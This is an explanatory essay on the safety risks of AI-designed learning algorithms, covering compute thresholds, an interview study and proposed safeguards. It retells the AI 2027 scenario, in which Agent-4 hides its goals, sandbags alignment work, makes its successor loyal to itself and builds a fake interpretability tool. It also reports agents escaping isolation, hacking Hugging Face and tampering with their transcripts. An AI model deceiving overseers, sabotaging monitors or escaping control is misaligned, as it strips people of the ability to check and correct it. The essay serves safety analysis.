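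When they wrote, Kokotajlo and colleagues believed that no leading company had done this in its best models. They suggest that the gain is too small to justify the less efficient training, because the network can no longer learn to predict many tokens at once. If they are right, people can read a model's reasoning today partly because nobody has found an efficient way to train the alternative. An AI that designs learning algorithms would work on finding more efficient ways to train networks.

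Continuous learning would cause a different problem. Developers usually test a model and then release it with the same weights. If a new algorithm updated the weights every day, as OpenBrain does with a model called Agent-2, test results might no longer apply to the model a few days later.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists safety and interpretability among the open problems for AI systems that modify their own algorithms or architectures. This concern is inferred from what the safety methods require, not from measured failures. To test it directly, researchers could give the same safety training to a standard model and to one with an AI-designed architecture, such as one from ASI-Evolve. They could then plant the same misbehaviour in both and compare how often probes and honeypots detect it.

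New algorithms might also make safety easier. A plain-code model of the kind Segerie and Gédéon propose would have no learned weights to decipher, and engineers could test each part separately. If it had 100 million lines, their rough estimate for human-like knowledge, and a reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, a full review would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of work for one person. A large company could do that once, but not after every weekly update.

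Readable code also appears in the darker of the scenario's two endings. A later system, Agent-4, learns to interpret tiny networks and extract their algorithms, then scales up its techniques and applies them to itself. *AI 2027* describes the result, Agent-5, as having much of its weights rewritten in "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code". Such code would be little help to OpenBrain's staff if only the system they needed to check could explain it. An AI system that designs purely for performance has no reason to keep its code short, so people who want readable successors would have to include readability when scoring its designs.

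### Checking the aims of a successor

Nobody can fully explain DiscoRL's learning rule, but its researchers can measure how well it trains an agent to play a game. A successor's aims are harder to measure than its score, because a test reveals only what happens under test conditions. An update rule could match gradient descent in every test and depart from it only in runs longer than any test. VeLO's performance declined in very long runs by accident, and a system trying to mislead its evaluators could cause a similar failure deliberately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix such problems.

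*AI 2027* illustrates this concern with two generations of fictional AI systems. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and its developer, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain has trained it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and can reward honesty only where it can check the answers. As a result, Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it hides these goals. OpenBrain expects it to design a successor, Agent-5, that follows the company's written rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

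When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to do the work badly. Probes also suggest that copies are thinking about deception and takeover when their tasks give them no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

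The monitors can't keep up with the new techniques. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so OpenBrain struggles to justify using either as a monitor and leaves most of the work to the much weaker Agent-2. The techniques behind Agent-5 could produce a better monitor, but Agent-3 doesn't understand them well enough to build one, and asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to do it would defeat the purpose. Agent-5 also builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

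In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down. Researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, their lies contradict each other, which helps reveal that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret networks and was hiding the results. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which still has the wrong aims but has to reason in English, so people can read its plans. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

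A story is not evidence that real systems would behave like this, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call their account of Agent-4's goals a guess. *AI 2027 Response*, a forum post, questions part of the plot, suggesting that Agent-4 might be reluctant to create Agent-5 without strong guarantees of its own, and might hold back the work to avoid being replaced. The scenario partly allows for this, because Agent-4 does hold back such research and has to work out how to make Agent-5 loyal. The story's most useful point, which holds whatever Agent-4's motives are, is that if only one system understands a new algorithm, nobody else can use it to build an independent check on that system.

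Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, would avoid this situation by keeping people involved in the research, which they call co-improvement. Developers would train AI systems to do research with people, from choosing the problem to designing experiments and analysing errors. They would also build benchmarks for these skills, as they already do for coding. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer because people could steer the work at each step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They also think it would be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things. If the approach succeeds, they still expect it to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself.

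Weston and Foerster's argument about safety is stronger than their argument about speed, although people who take part in the research could still miss a hidden flaw. The argument about speed fits current agents, which often need human help with longer tasks. It may not hold for later agents, because any work left to people would become the bottleneck, and a company whose agents could do all the work would be under pressure to remove people from it. Weston and Foerster report no experiments, so the size of this tradeoff between safety and speed is unknown.

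### Rules based on training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a learning algorithm ten times as efficient could produce an equally capable one with 5 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would no longer apply. The new model could still be classified as posing systemic risk, because the Act as adopted in 2024 also allows the European Commission to designate models below the threshold and to change the threshold.

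Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, the model would fall below the limit after about 10 months, and the full tenfold saving would take 15. At the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use, these periods would be about 18 and 25 months. If AI systems made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the model could fall below the limit in one or two months.

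Regulators could lower the limit to 10²⁴ operations to catch the more efficient model. But this would also cover a weak model trained with the old algorithm on 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of what that algorithm needed to produce the capable model. When developers use algorithms of very different efficiency, no single limit separates capable models from weak ones.

Defenders of compute limits can reply that inventing an algorithm and running the resulting model both take computing power. A search that used as much computing as five full training runs of the efficient model would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule that counted the search would put the developer over the limit even though no single run exceeds it.

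A large AI workforce would also need a lot of hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, if future expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but a workforce of that size would require data centres that are hard to hide. Reducing the computing power needed to train a model doesn't automatically reduce the amount needed to run it.

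These replies apply better to the inventor of an algorithm than to someone who copies it, because only the inventor has to run the search. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have to smuggle out several terabytes to steal a model's weights, while many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on by word of mouth. Some harms would also need only a few copies of a model. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could run on one gaming graphics card, limits on computing power would offer very little protection.

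A rule could instead depend on what a company's systems can do. Chan and colleagues suggest that the strictest reporting and auditing duties should apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of it. This would cover a system that designs learning algorithms using little computing power, but testing ability is much harder than counting computing operations.

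### Whether this level of ability is a special boundary

A sceptic can accept that AI-designed learning algorithms carry risks but see no reason to set a capability threshold for them, because other abilities may become dangerous first. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems could surpass people at hacking or mathematics long before they surpass them in general. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Without needing a new learning algorithm, agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

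An AI model that helps design viruses could be dangerous even if it has no knowledge of machine learning. AI could also speed up vaccine design, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient, while a virus spreads by itself.

Some AI researchers also doubt that automated AI research will have a clear starting point. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who expects the change to be "much more gradual" than somebody trying it one day and getting it working. Another thinks a limit set at automated AI research might look silly in hindsight, because reaching that point might be "not that big of a deal".

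The opposing view, raised in 18 of the study's 25 interviews, is that automated AI research makes other risks worse by speeding up development of the abilities behind them. Both views could be right, since something can amplify other dangers without having a sharp starting point. But unlike better hacking, algorithm design can change how models learn and reason, and so weaken the methods people use to check them. Retesting those methods at the algorithm-design threshold is therefore sensible, even if the other dangers grow smoothly.

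### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025: seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five people from other businesses and non-profit organisations. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, the study defined the relevant systems as those that can meaningfully contribute to developing frontier models, a much lower bar than designing learning algorithms without human direction.

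Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the study's 25 participants said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The study itself gives a more cautious account: only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth.

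Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student suggested a milestone close to the algorithm-design threshold, in which an AI system proposes the next paradigm for post-training and verifies that it works at a scale of about 30 billion weights. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers attributed their confidence to seeing rapid progress first-hand, and sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors.

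Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. In the study's abstract, the figure for those who expected growing internal use is 17 of 25. The main reasons for keeping models internal were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce computing power for research. Those who expected public release often pointed to the companies' need for revenue.

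The participants disagreed about red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. One proposal, from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A forecaster in the study argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it matches the actual risk. For example, a ban on AI-designed update rules that save more than 5 per cent of training compute would be fairly easy to apply, but it could block a harmless rule that saves 6 per cent and allow a dangerous one that saves 4 per cent. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that governments would set limits too early and block useful work, or too late to matter.

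Almost all of the 25 participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, but only five clearly said they preferred these to fixed limits. These results can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement or personal contacts, which probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously. One person devised the categories for the answers, and a language model helped sort the answers for the charts.

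### Proposed safeguards

Chan and 21 colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, also give priority to information. They suggest that governments require companies to report, in a standard form, how much AI systems contribute to their research and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient. The reports could also cover oversight of these systems and any incidents involving them. They say current mandatory rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which measurements to report. If companies keep their best research models for themselves, a rule that applies only at public release would come too late.

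Independent evaluators could test a system before its developer uses it internally. They could also work inside the company, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. These arrangements would let them examine an AI-designed algorithm before the developer uses it to train a large model, provided they have the expertise to understand the algorithm.

Other proposals would limit the research itself. Governments could allow automated research to continue only if it is adequately monitored, or cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Data-centre operators and AI companies could prepare to pause particular research workloads, and countries could develop tools to verify that others are keeping to an agreed pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. A cap on capabilities would need a measure of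 progress that companies can't easily manipulate.

They also propose running some automated research on networks with no outside connection. This would help prevent theft and escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. It wouldn't catch a flaw hidden in a new learning algorithm, because the algorithm has to leave the isolated network before anyone else can use it. A separate team could check for such flaws by reimplementing the algorithm from its description and training small models with both versions. If the results differed by more than chance, the original code would probably contain an error or something missing from the description. The comparison would miss a flaw in the description itself, or one that appeared only in large models.
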